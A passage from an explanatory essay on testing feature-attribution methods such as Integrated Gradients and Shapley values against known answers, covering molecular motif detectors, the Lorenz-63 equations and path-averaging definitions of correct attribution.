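which stays at zero until t is about 0.91. Shortly after that, a little more signal from the outside carbon raises the final output, and IG credits the carbon for it. At full strength the carbon makes no difference, since the network detects the motif with or without it. The error comes from molecules made of partial atoms, which exist only on the path.

Exact Shapley attribution should not make this mistake, because it either includes an atom completely or leaves it out. But Matuszek and colleagues sampled a limited number of orders, and for most motifs the sampled version ranked the atoms perfectly less often than IG did, though larger samples helped. A motif atom gets credit only in orders where it is the last of its motif to be added, so a small sample can give some atoms no credit.

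Matuszek and colleagues then used what they had learned to make IG fail, rebuilding one detector with extra layers that pass redundant signals between neighbours. The new network gave the same answers on the real molecules they tested, but IG's share of perfect rankings dropped from 100% to 7.6%. The two networks differ on the partial molecules along the path, so this result does not contradict implementation invariance.

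Another network, with a more conventional design, detects fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. IG did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules. This is partly because of the baseline. The network represents oxygen by a list of zeros, which is also how it represents a missing atom, so oxygen gets no attribution. The atom next to the fluorine also gets none, but for a different reason. The network's output depends on that atom's presence but not on its features, and the test assigns attribution only to features.

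Matuszek and colleagues warn that none of this shows how common such failures are in trained networks.

### A chaotic system with known equations

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* takes its known answer from physics. It uses the equations of the Lorenz-63 system:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Two of the equations contain a product of variables. The researchers trained a network to forecast the state a short time ahead almost perfectly, then computed attributions for its forecasts. They built three reference answers by applying three formulas to the true equations: the slope at the input, that slope multiplied by the input, and IG's integral. The integral is also the reference for Shapley attribution, and the slope multiplied by the input is also the reference for layer-wise relevance propagation. IG's reference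 uses the same straight line and the same baseline, the average state, but takes its slopes from the true equations instead of the network.

The attribution methods gave the correct sign in 90% to 100% of cases when compared with references built for their own family of methods. The sizes of the attributions correlated with those references at 0.86 to 0.99, except for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. This correlation fell to 0.19 to 0.33 when the reference was built for another family. The study concludes that the families answer different questions and that no single true explanation exists.

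This design can reveal that a network has learned the wrong slopes. Agreement with the physics was worst in the stable regions, where the forecasts were best, because errors grow slowly there and a network can forecast well even with incorrect slopes. It cannot reveal a fault in IG's path or baseline, or in how IG divides the effects of interactions among the inputs, because the reference has the same fault. The study does not separate the errors that come from these sources.

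It also says that IG and Shapley attribution are guaranteed to agree only for additive models, but Sun and Sundararajan's theorem extends the guarantee to multilinear functions. Each rate of change in the Lorenz equations is multilinear, so the two methods divide it among the inputs identically. They can differ on the forecasts, because following the equations over time produces more complicated functions.

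### What a known answer can mean for a product

The third Lorenz equation contains the term xy, which is also the function in the running example. Physicists know the equation exactly, but they cannot determine from it whether x's share of the rise of 5 is 1, 2 or 3.

The equation gives the output for every combination of inputs. A test can use it to check which variables matter, how far the output moves when one of them changes, and how large the interaction is. These facts don't determine how to divide the interaction among the inputs. An earlier benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues, which the Lorenz study describes, had a true contribution for every input, but only because its function was additively separable and so had no interactions to divide.

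The author of each test with interactions must therefore decide what counts as a correct attribution. Matuszek and colleagues check only how the atoms are ranked. A motif of three atoms behaves like a product of three switches, and shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would pass as easily as three equal shares. They acknowledge that a perfect score doesn't show whether the sizes of the attributions are right.

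Kapishnikov and colleagues define the true attribution as the average over all possible paths. On a round trip that ends where it began, each path's attributions cancel those of its reverse, so every input's true attribution is zero. They applied IG and Guided IG along the sides of random triangles of images and measured how far the totals were from zero. On one network, Guided IG's squared error was about a quarter of IG's. IG always fails this test when the model is a product and the triangle encloses an area. In the earlier ranking example, x₁'s attributions add up to −1 on a round trip through the three items. Each leg satisfies the axioms that single out IG, so the nonzero total is an error only under Kapishnikov and colleagues' definition.

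The same would happen with a benchmark that listed exact shares. If its author declared 2 and 3 correct for the product, the logarithmic path would be off by 0.07 on each share, and IG would be off by the same amount if the author chose 1.93 and 3.07 instead. A benchmark could avoid this problem by scoring the separate effects (1 and 2) and the interaction (2), which anyone can verify by running the model on four combinations of input values.
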